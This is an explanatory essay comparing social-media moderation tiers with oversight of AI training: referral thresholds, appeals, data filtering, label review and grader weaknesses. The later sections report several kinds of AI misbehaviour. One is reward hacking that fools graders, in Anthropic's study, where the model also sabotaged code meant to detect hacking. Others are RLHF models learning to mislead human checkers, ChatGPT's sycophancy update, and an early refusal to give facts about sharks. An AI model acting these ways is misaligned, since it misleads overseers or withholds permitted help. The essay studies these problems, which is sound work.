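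Under a rule based on expected harm, referral would depend on how likely an attack was, regardless of when it might happen. If missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as sending police to a harmless person, a referral is worthwhile once the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.1%. At that probability, however, police would investigate roughly 1,000 harmless people for every attacker. OpenAI has argued that alerting the authorities more widely could cause harm, for example when police arrive at someone's home. That objection is reasonable, but it is a better argument for raising the probability threshold than for requiring that the attack be imminent.

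People still disagree about who made the decision. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 21 September 2026 (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff, and cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*). OpenAI denies that particular executives took part, according to a South Korean legal column (정, 2026, *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*). The column adds that nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, or that a report would have prevented the attack.

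The column also points out that companies may have an incentive not to screen conversations, because actively screening them could bring greater legal responsibility than never looking. It recommends that companies settle in advance who decides on referrals and by what criteria, and keep a record that nobody can later alter. Such a record would have helped here, since the dispute is largely about who decided what.

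### Referrals after the shooting

Later in February, OpenAI wrote to the Canadian government that Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account, which the ban had evidently not covered. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* reports that the company had changed its procedures and would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

Altman apologised in April. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) quotes the province's premier, David Eby, calling the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Eby had already called for a national threshold for reports by AI companies, so that the companies would no longer decide for themselves whether to report.

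OpenAI explained in its post of 28 April that its criteria are flexible because a user may not mention the target, means or timing of an attack. It still described the test as whether the risk is imminent and credible. How OpenAI would treat another case like this one depends on how loosely its staff interpret "imminent".

On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. The number could reflect better detection, a lower threshold for referral or more users, and it does not measure how many referrals were justified.

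OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases as evidence that referrals help. In one, a Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so his detention began in June, before the quarter OpenAI was reporting on. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received only his messages and not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, they had less context than OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to have.

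OpenAI is also adding responses milder than a ban. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several conversations end this way. A report on how well OpenAI's safeguards work is due in early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not promised to include the number of bans or automatically ended chats.

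### Bans, appeals and errors

Anthropic publishes worldwide figures for bans and appeals. The 2025 figures here come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, and the percentages follow from the totals:

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
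| Appeals, as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Successful appeals, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, while the success rate of appeals more than tripled. As with YouTube in 2020, the share of decisions that users appealed hardly changed, so the higher success rate may well mean that more bans were wrong. Anthropic's appeal reviewers may also have become more lenient, or the reasons for bans, which include signing up from an unsupported country as well as misuse, may have changed.

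Applying the 10.6% success rate to every ban would give about 1.2 million mistakes, which is probably a large overestimate. Rechecking a random sample of bans, as Meta does with removals, would give a proper estimate, but Anthropic's transparency page doesn't include one.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists child-safety reports and government requests for data, but no worldwide totals for bans or appeals. The company's EU reports contain more detail, but OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that they count warnings as suspensions, so the suspension total is higher than the number of locked accounts. The 2024 report discussed the accuracy of account decisions without giving an error rate.

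Both companies let banned users appeal. Anthropic has a form, and its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* warns that replies are taking longer than usual. OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through its support service, and the 2024 EU report states that a person reviews appeals against account bans. These routes cover bans and other enforcement, but neither company describes a way to appeal a single blocked answer. The shopkeeper could rephrase her question about solvents, which is quicker than any appeal, but the company might never learn that the refusal was a mistake.

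Some people who use OpenAI's models through another company's software have even less recourse. That company can give OpenAI an anonymous identifier for each of its users, and OpenAI may block an identifier over suspicious biology or chemistry requests. According to its *Safety checks*, OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so even a user who proved the block was a mistake would stay blocked under that identifier.

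Neither company describes an outside body that, like the Oversight Board, can overturn its decisions worldwide. EU users have some rights to outside dispute settlement, but Appeals Centre Europe's latest report covers only social media platforms. For most users, the company that imposed the ban also makes the final decision on it, unless the user goes to court.

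## Tiered review of AI training data

When a classifier blocks a dangerous answer, the underlying knowledge stays in the model. Developers can also review the training data. They use tiered review to remove dangerous text before training begins and to judge the example answers that later teach the model how to behave.

### A word list and a classifier

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of that collection. Theirs had about 410 million web documents, plus 89 million for a shorter final stage that included more science. The cascade had three steps:

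1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of papers on sensitive biology. A document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training set.
2. A document with two or more goes to a small classifier, which scores it for sensitive content.
3. If any part of the document scores above 0.0105, the system leaves the whole document out.

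The word list escalated 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of those in the final stage. The classifier cleared nearly half of the escalated final-stage documents, so the cascade removed 4.96% of the documents in that stage. A threshold as low as about 0.01 fits the cost rule for thresholds, because losing one harmless document among hundreds of millions does little harm. At a threshold of 0.5, the cascade would have removed only 2.02%.

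Building and running the full cascade took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Most of that computation went to a large language model that prepared examples for the classifier. Without the word list, the classifier would have had to read about 12 times as many documents. If those were of similar length, running the classifier would have taken roughly 3% as much computation as training the model. The word list therefore saves computation but is not essential, so a developer worried about what it misses could drop it. A social media platform whose next tier is human reviewers does not have that option.

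O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on each version of the data and tested it on biology questions related to weapons. Guessing would score about 25% on either test:

| Filter | Final-stage documents removed | Multiple choice | Judging each answer separately | General tests, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
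| Word list only, with the classifier added in the final stage | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 5.0% | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Every filter removed 40% to 50% of the model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice test, and almost all of it on the harder test. General ability barely changed. The models trained with the classifier scored slightly higher on general tests than the one trained with the word list alone, but each row describes a single model, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

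### What the filter lets through

The word list caught 98% of the sensitive documents in a labelled test set, but that set consisted mainly of scientific papers, rewritten versions of them and web pages that the list had already flagged. Nobody tested it on web pages that it had passed. A forum post that explained a laboratory technique in everyday words could pass the list without counting as a miss, and it would never reach the classifiers in later tiers. The filter also had an advantage in the tests, because the papers that supplied its terms came from a collection that included sources for the test questions.

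Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. The filtered models did well on questions about sensitive biology when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web may therefore find the information that filtering removed from its training data.

People who download a model can also train it further on the missing material. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Undoing the filter is still cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost at under $100 for someone who already has suitable text. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that analyse proteins, and about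 $80 of computing restored the lost ability even in the largest model. Getting good data may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the sensitive-biology dataset they used belongs to a set of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering training data is more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs precise facts that appear in few documents to explain a laboratory method, but can be abusive without any particular facts.

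Outsiders can't easily tell how well commercial developers filter training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the documents published with models often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computation the filtering took.

### When a better second tier makes things worse

Anthropic also tried a cascade, with a less encouraging result. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions performed best, scoring 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers combined it with the small model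 in a two-step filter.

The two-step filter did worse than the small model alone, and the language model trained on its output even became slightly better at the weapons questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that their ranking of the classifiers was misleading because they had tested the classifiers on AI-written documents, which may differ from real training text. Before adding an upper tier, a developer should therefore test it on the documents that will reach it.

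They settled on the small model alone, which lowered the trained model's accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so this removed a third of the trained model's advantage over guessing. They found no significant loss on other tests.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used larger models to help label a sample of 128,000 documents, then trained a small classifier on those labels to screen everything else. The classifier removed individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents, so an article about farming could lose a sentence on disease and keep the rest.

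The researchers used ordinary medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest models, token filtering reduced medical ability to a level that an unfiltered model could reach with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. These models were small by current standards, but the effect grew with model size.

Rathi and Radford also deliberately corrupted some of the classifier's labels. When the classifier was fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removal can compensate, because an aggressive filter still removes a larger share of the medical text than of the harmless text. But the model then loses some general ability, which a developer can partly recover by training a larger model.

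### Who decides which answer is better

After pretraining, developers teach a chatbot which answers people prefer. A judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that an LLM judge's bias or overconfidence can distort training, and reports that many systems therefore keep some human supervision. Developers then have to decide which examples people should see.

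The simplest way to decide what to escalate is by confidence. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), an AI judge whose confidence is too low passes the comparison to another judge, and the system guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. It often agreed with people more than the strongest judge did alone. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a similar system for an online retailer, which sends each item to a quick model, to a slower one that reasons step by step, or to a person if both are likely to fail.

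Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for labels that don't fit the rest:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers.
2. A reward model learns from those labels and then scores the same answers.
3. The system subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score. A margin of 1.5 means that the reward model gives the label an 82% chance of being right. At a margin of −1, the chance is 27%.
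4. People relabel pairs with low margins. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly contradicts the label, the system reverses the label without asking anyone.
5. A new reward model learns from the human labels, which count four times, and from the AI labels that look safest. The process then repeats.

The method came close to the accuracy of full human labelling with a small share of the labels:

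| | Helpful and harmless answers | Summaries of Reddit posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training pairs | 161,000 | 93,000 |
| Share labelled by people | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after routing | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Gain per human label, compared with choosing pairs at random | 15.9 times | 5.3 times |

Choosing the right pairs did little for accuracy on its own. In a test on the first dataset with a weaker judge, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% when human labels got extra weight and doubtful AI labels were excluded. Without those two steps, accuracy reached only 75.8%, because the many AI labels outweighed the few human ones.

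The small human share is probably optimistic. Xu and colleagues used the datasets' existing human labels rather than recruiting people to label the pairs, and they reversed the 20% to 25% that a reward model trained on all the labels disagreed with. This may have corrected many real mistakes, but it also made the labels easier for another reward model to match.

The pairs most worth checking may not be the most useful for training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selects which answers to label, and two of its methods favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. The approach matched or beat simpler methods with as little as one sixth of the labelled data. A developer might therefore train mainly on clear cases and have its experts study the unclear ones.

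### Turning expert decisions into instructions

An expert who corrects one label fixes one example, but an expert who explains the correction can improve the judge's instructions. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this on transcripts of tutoring sessions. Two experts had spent six months refining the instructions for labelling tutors' remarks. The researchers went back to the first draft and had six language models apply it to 6,595 remarks. They measured disagreement as

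*D* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* / log₂ *n*,

where *n* is the number of models and *p* is the share that chose each label. *D* is 0 when all six agree, 0.39 when they split three against three, and 1 when each chooses a different label.

Experts then labelled some of the most disputed remarks and gave their reasons, which a language model used to rewrite the instructions. With the new instructions, the models' labels matched the experts' 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the instructions that had taken six months to develop. When experts instead answered general questions about the disputes without seeing the transcripts, agreement rose to 60.5% at best. Two automatic methods revised the instructions without expert labels, and the results were worse than the first draft.

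This is a good improvement for a few hours of expert time, although more than a third of the labels were still wrong by the experts' standard. The method also misses remarks to which all six models give the same wrong label, because their disagreement score is zero.

### Three ways to spend 2,000 expert reviews

Suppose that an LLM judge labels 100,000 pairs of answers and gets 10,000 wrong. The developer can pay experts to review 2% of the pairs, or 2,000. A second judge has also labelled everything, which divides the pairs into four groups:

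| First judge | Second judge | Pairs | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unsure | Disagrees | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Unsure | Agrees | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Confident | Disagrees | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Confident | Agrees | 80,000 | 4,000 |

The developer doesn't know the last column. If the experts choose pairs at random within the groups they target, and never make mistakes, they can expect these results:

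| Where the reviews go | Wrong labels found | Wrong labels out of reach |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2,000 where the first judge is unsure | 800 | 6,000 |
| 2,000 where the judges disagree | 667 | 5,000 |
| 1,500 where the first judge is unsure, 500 at random from all pairs | 650 | None, but most stay unseen |

Reviewing the least confident labels finds the most mistakes here, but it can't reveal any that the judge made confidently. Suppose one pair concerns the shopkeeper's photograph. One answer describes her caption as an insult, and the other correctly describes it as bitterness about the vandalism. If the judge picked the first answer with high confidence, its label would be wrong and no expert would review the pair.

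Reviewing disagreements could catch that pair if the second judge understood the caption. It would miss every mistake the judges share, so its usefulness depends on how different they are. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that judges with different names or instructions may be near copies. After finding that agreement depended more on the underlying model than on the kind of expert it was told to imitate, He and colleagues took their six models from different companies. Asking the same model to play a doctor and then a lawyer is therefore a poor substitute for a second judge.

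Reviewing 500 labels at random finds only about 50 mistakes, 150 fewer than the first plan, but it is the only plan that checks the largest group, where both judges are confident and agree. About 400 of the 500 labels come from that group, and about 20 of those 400 turn out to be wrong. From this the developer can estimate that the group contains between roughly 2,300 and 5,700 mistakes.

That price is low because fixing 800 labels only reduces the error rate from 10% to 9.2%. The reviews are worth much more if they reveal a pattern. For instance, if half of the 20 hidden mistakes came from preferring the longer answer, one new instruction might correct around 2,000 labels.

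A random sample this small can easily miss a rare mistake. If such a mistake could be dangerous, such as approving instructions for making a poison, the developer should search for it directly and have experts read all the results, however confident the judges are.

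## Where the comparison with AI training holds and where it fails

Tiered review of training data resembles content moderation to people who have worked in moderation, and several of them want AI developers to learn from that experience. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early rules and later headed trust and safety at OpenAI, applies the comparison to training itself. In a talk transcribed in Iyer (2024), *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*, he said that platforms moderate badly mainly because classification is hard. Few people object to breastfeeding photographs, for example, but reviewers struggle to separate them consistently from other nudity. Developers who train a chatbot on feedback face the same difficulty, because somebody has to sort its answers into better and worse. When ChatGPT launched, it would not give facts about sharks, because OpenAI had trained it to treat violence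 as bad and it generalized much too widely.

The Berkman Klein Center lists Willner as a co-founder of Zentropi, which makes a content classifier, so he has a commercial interest in treating classification as the central problem. He is still right about training, because a reward model learns from bad labels as well as good ones.

Members of the Oversight Board base the comparison on institutions. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, want people to be able to object to a chatbot's false or harmful answers, get a reply and reach a person in severe cases. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, accept that moderation differs from AI governance but call many of its structural principles "eminently portable", since both concern private companies with great power over the public. The Oversight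 Board also made the case in an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The Board wants to work for such companies, so its members are also promoting their own institution.

Trust and safety practitioners mostly offer advice about working habits. Vykhrest (2025) draws on her time at TikTok in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* to argue that safety added after launch costs more and works less well than safety designed in from the start. David Sullivan, who runs an industry partnership on trust and safety, says in the podcast *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025) that he thinks AI companies' teams for catastrophic risk, responsible AI, and trust and safety don't talk to each other enough.

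### Why some think the frame misleads

A former member of Meta's generative AI safety team argues in *Speed-Running Content Moderation* that platforms spent 15 years on the wrong question, whether a post should stay up or come down. A chatbot writes answers instead of hosting posts, so the useful question is what those answers should say. Developers should settle that in training, and if an output filter still has to catch many bad answers, something went wrong earlier.

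This argument is persuasive about where to spend money, but developers still have to classify outputs. Someone has to judge which of two answers is better, and that label is as binary as a decision to remove a post.

*Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, by Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, dates from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. They thought moderation was a good comparison for a plain chatbot, because a single bad answer usually does little harm. For a model with access to someone's email, they preferred the comparison with software security, where one failure can be catastrophic and irreversible. They expected the moderation analogy to weaken as AI systems gained autonomy, which the systems have since done.

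A deeper objection is that "alignment", according to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, originally meant the problem of making an AI system that people can safely delegate to and trust not to act against them. A moderator only needs to know whether a post breaks a rule, whereas someone who delegates work to a model needs to know how it will behave in situations no reviewer has seen, and a record of approved answers is weak evidence of that.

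### Undoing a mistake

Meta can restore a wrongly removed post and cancel the strike. The correction often comes late, but the damage is usually limited to that post unless a hash bank or a classifier repeats the decision on other posts.

A wrong training label is even easier to correct before training, when the developer can delete it. After training, its influence is spread across the model's parameters and mixed with that of every other example. The cleanest remedy is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the mistake and train again from there. If a developer finds after ten equal stages of training that the third used bad labels, it has to repeat the last eight.

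Training an existing model further costs less but is less reliable. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta data scientist, pointed out in the podcast that a model can keep a capability that later training was meant to remove. O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in safeguards added after pretraining.

Some training mistakes, however, can be reversed quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and three days later it began restoring the previous version. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a fault in the newest update that anyone could notice. A subtle fault from an early stage, found after several later models had built on it, would be much harder to undo. A developer also can't recall copies of a model it has published for download.

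### Training examples don't complain

In Colombia, 210 successful appeals eventually alerted Meta to one wrongly banned cartoon. By contrast, when a label in a training set is wrong, no user loses a post and no bystander reports the error. If the judge prefers an answer that misreads the shopkeeper's caption, no user will object on the other answer's behalf, because a model wrote both.

Complaints can arise once people use the finished chatbot, but they are a poor substitute. Users may not know that an answer is wrong, and Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that outsiders rarely see it. Some people harmed by an answer never asked the question. A solar contractor in Minnesota, for example, sued Google over false statements about the business in its AI-written search summaries. Even when a complaint succeeds, nobody can easily trace the answer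 to the labels that produced it.

It is also unsafe to turn users' reactions directly into training signals. On a platform, a complaint leads to a review of a decision, whereas the GPT-4o update added a reward based directly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but trials with users had looked good, and OpenAI gave more weight to the measurements.

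### Training searches for the grader's weaknesses

People who want to get around a platform's filter have to find a gap and tell each other about it. AI training can similarly reinforce behavior that exploits gaps in a filter, without anyone intending it.

Suppose a model solves half of its programming tasks honestly, but in one attempt in 1,000 it uses a trick that makes the grader report success. A simple kind of training keeps the attempts that pass and makes the model produce more like them. Tricks always pass and honest attempts pass half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a trick. Tricks make up about 3% of attempts after five rounds, 51% after ten and 97% after 15. Real training also improves the honest attempts, so tricks spread more slowly. But a check of 100 attempts before training would have found no trick nine times in ten, and the grader's error rate would have looked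 excellent.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, examines what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task. The researchers gave a model documents describing several such tricks, including ending a program early so that the testing software recorded a pass. They then trained it on programming tasks from Claude's training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

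The model learned to cheat on programming tasks, and at about the same time it began to misbehave on unrelated tests. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training, which used chat-like questions, made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

In AI training, approving one kind of bad behaviour can encourage others, so a grader's mistake can do harm beyond the task being graded. Moderation has no real equivalent. A spammer who gets a post past a filter does not become more likely to send death threats.

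The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose vulnerable tasks. They also found a simple countermeasure, which was to tell the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. That makes the problem look more manageable, though a developer can add such an instruction only if it suspects that its grader has a weakness.

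### Work that reviewers can't judge

Moderators can understand the posts they review, but this gives them only a partial advantage over people who oversee AI training. At Facebook, Willner once asked 12 colleagues who had done this work for a year to decide independently which images they would report as child sexual abuse material. They agreed about 40% of the time.

Those colleagues could all see what was in the pictures but disagreed about where to draw the line. A reviewer who checks a long program or specialist research may not see the mistake. More discussion can settle a disagreement, but it won't help reviewers who have all missed the same mistake.

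Training can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented in 2025, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human-style feedback and then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The models became better at convincing people but not at answering correctly. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming tasks. The time limits were tight, but Gray had less than a minute per post at Facebook, and a developer with millions of answers to grade will be tempted to set limits too.

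A cascade relies on someone at a higher tier being better able to judge the case. Meta could have found an Igbo speaker for the Nigerian video. But for some of the work AI now does, no specialist can check the result in a reasonable time, so the final tier may approve whatever reaches it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) cites a warning from the legal scholar Koulu that keeping a human in the loop can become an "empty procedural shell".

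This limit affects some tasks more than others. Computers can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to follow the proof to trust it, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Tests of a program offer weaker protection, as Anthropic's experiment showed. Advice, strategy and research plans often can't be checked mechanically, so a developer has to either break the work into parts that people can judge or accept more uncertainty.

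### When the judge and the model share blind spots

If people can't keep up, another model can do the grading, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it grades. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are after allowing for their accuracy. Two very accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. In simplified form, the measure is

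similarity = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is how often the models agree and *E* is how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent.

Suppose a judge and a model each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 82 questions and share one mistake. If they actually agree on 94, the similarity is 0.67 and they share seven mistakes. The judge's accuracy is 90% in both cases, but in the second it would approve seven of the model's ten wrong answers.

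Goel and colleagues found that LLM judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for the models' ability. They also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. This weakens the standard remedy of using a judge from another developer. Such a judge is still better than a copy of the model being judged, but a developer should measure how much the two models' mistakes overlap on questions with known answers before relying on it.

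Platforms had a cruder version of this problem when a second reviewer misread the Colombian cartoon the same way the first had. Their reviewers at least came from many countries and backgrounds, and appeals brought in someone with a strong reason to disagree.

### Five per cent wrong, in two patterns

Willner and Ravi Iyer both see consistency as an advantage of AI review. Willner argued that a model's biases at least stay stable long enough to study, whereas moderators leave after about nine months and their biases leave with them. Iyer thought AI would fix inconsistency but not bias. Consistency is a real gain for moderation, but in training, inconsistent mistakes can be less harmful than consistent ones.

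Suppose that a developer has 100,000 pairs of answers, and that 5% of the labels pick the worse answer. Of these pairs, 6,250 concern one kind of task, such as repairing a program:

| | Mistakes spread at random | Mistakes concentrated in repairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong labels in total | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong labels among 6,250 repairs | about 313 (5%) | 5,000 (80%) |
| Wrong labels among 93,750 other pairs | about 4,687 (5%) | 0 |
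| Labels on repairs that favour the better answer | 19 to 1 | 1 to 4 |

The effect of a 5% overall error rate in the labels depends on how the mistakes are distributed. If they are random, the better answer still wins 19 of 20 comparisons in every kind of task, and a reward model learns the right preference, though a little less firmly than it would from perfect labels. If they are concentrated in repair tasks, the reward model learns to prefer bad repairs, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce them.

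On a platform, both patterns would mean 5,000 wrong decisions. The concentrated pattern might be more unfair if all the mistakes affected posts in one language, but it would not produce more mistakes by itself.

Random mistakes badly weakened Rathi and Radford's data filter, and they can also do harm on a rare task, which may have too few examples for the good labels to outweigh the bad. Consistent mistakes are easier to fix once somebody notices the pattern, so a developer that relies on one consistent judge should spend much of its human effort looking for patterns.

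### What developers can do that platforms can't

A platform has to decide while a post is gathering views, but a developer can leave a doubtful example out of training for a month without making any user worse off. It can also throw the example away, because nobody has a right to appear in a training set the way the shopkeeper has a claim to her post, and the developer can often generate a replacement.

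Developers can also repeat a decision. If they improve a judge's instructions, they can relabel last year's data and train two small models, one on each set of labels, to see what difference the new instructions make. Meta can recheck old posts, but it can't rerun an election to see what better moderation would have changed.

A developer can also keep much better records. It can store the exact version of the judge, its instructions and its score for every label, and run the same judge again on a disputed example. Willner observed that a human moderator who made 1,000 decisions yesterday can seldom explain any one of them. The developer can also choose what to review regardless of which users complain loudest or have a contact at the company.

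These advantages shrink in reinforcement learning, where the model generates new answers throughout training and needs scores for them before the next update. A person who takes ten minutes per answer would leave expensive computers idle. Developers can still save the answers and study a sample afterwards, but by then the model has already learned from the scores. Competition adds time pressure too, since a company that could delay training for a month may not want to.

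### Which platform lessons transfer

| Platform lesson | For AI training |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for automatic decisions and human review | Transfers with changes |
| Random audits | Transfers |
| Appeals | Fails for training data, partly transfers for answers |
| An independent top tier | Transfers with changes |

Thresholds change because discarding a training example loses so little value. Let *p* be the chance that a label is wrong, *L* the harm from training on a wrong label, *r* the cost of a review and *d* the value lost by discarding the example. Using the label has an expected harm of *pL*, so review is the best choice only if *r* is smaller than both *pL* and *d*. With *L* = 10, *r* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, the developer should use labels with *p* below 0.01 and discard the rest without review. If the example is of a rare and important kind, with *d* = 2, an expert should review it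 whenever *p* is above 0.05.

Paying an expert to review a common example is worthwhile mainly for what the review reveals about similar examples. A developer that discarded every hard case would produce a model with no training on them. The shark problem suggests how a model behaves when its training uses too crude a distinction.

Random audits work almost the same way in AI training, and developers can do them more thoroughly than platforms because they have the records. Auditors who checked 500 labels from the example above would find about 25 mistakes in either column. They would find the concentrated pattern only if they noted the kind of task, which would show that about 25 of some 31 repairs were wrong. Developers also need to repeat audits during training, since a trick that was too rare to find at the start can dominate by the end. Where people can't judge the work directly, the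 audit should include tasks with answers that the developer already knows.

Appeals don't work for training data because there is nobody to bring them. Disagreement between judges can substitute for a complaint, but judges who all miss the same problem won't disagree about it. For a chatbot's answers, the procedure that Carozza and Nossel propose would be useful if staff responded to each upheld objection by searching for similar labels. A developer could also adapt Meta's circuit breaker by suspending a grading instruction after experts overturn several of the labels it produced.

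Independence matters at least as much in AI, because a developer sets the test and profits from passing it. Fortune (2026) complains that the companies building the models are "deciding what counts as passing". Belli adds that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 rely mainly on companies' own assessments. Outside auditors solve only part of this problem. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns of a conflict of interest when developers choose their auditors. It prefers compulsory liability insurance, because insurers could lose money if they judged a developer too leniently.

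Yoshino and Lemos would give an outside body irrevocable funding, fixed terms for its members and the power to make some binding decisions. They credit Anthropic with a trust whose appointees now hold a majority on its board of directors, but object that the trust's governing agreement is secret and its trustees serve only one-year terms. The record of their own Board gives mixed support for these conditions. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition with more than 250 members urged the Board to resign after Meta changed its policies without consulting it.

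The Board's usual method of ruling on individual cases would not work for training, because a ruling on one label among millions would change nothing. A founding Board member argues in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that a body which only reacts to individual cases is "structurally too slow for AI". The opinion on cross-check is a better precedent, because for it the Board examined a whole system of review, including its incentives and what it failed to measure. An outside body could examine a developer's graders and audit results in the same way. It would need a legal right to the records, and it would need to act before release, while the developer can still return to an earlier copy of the model. Belli, who helped to found Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, recalls that platforms voluntarily opened their data to researchers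 and later withdrew it.
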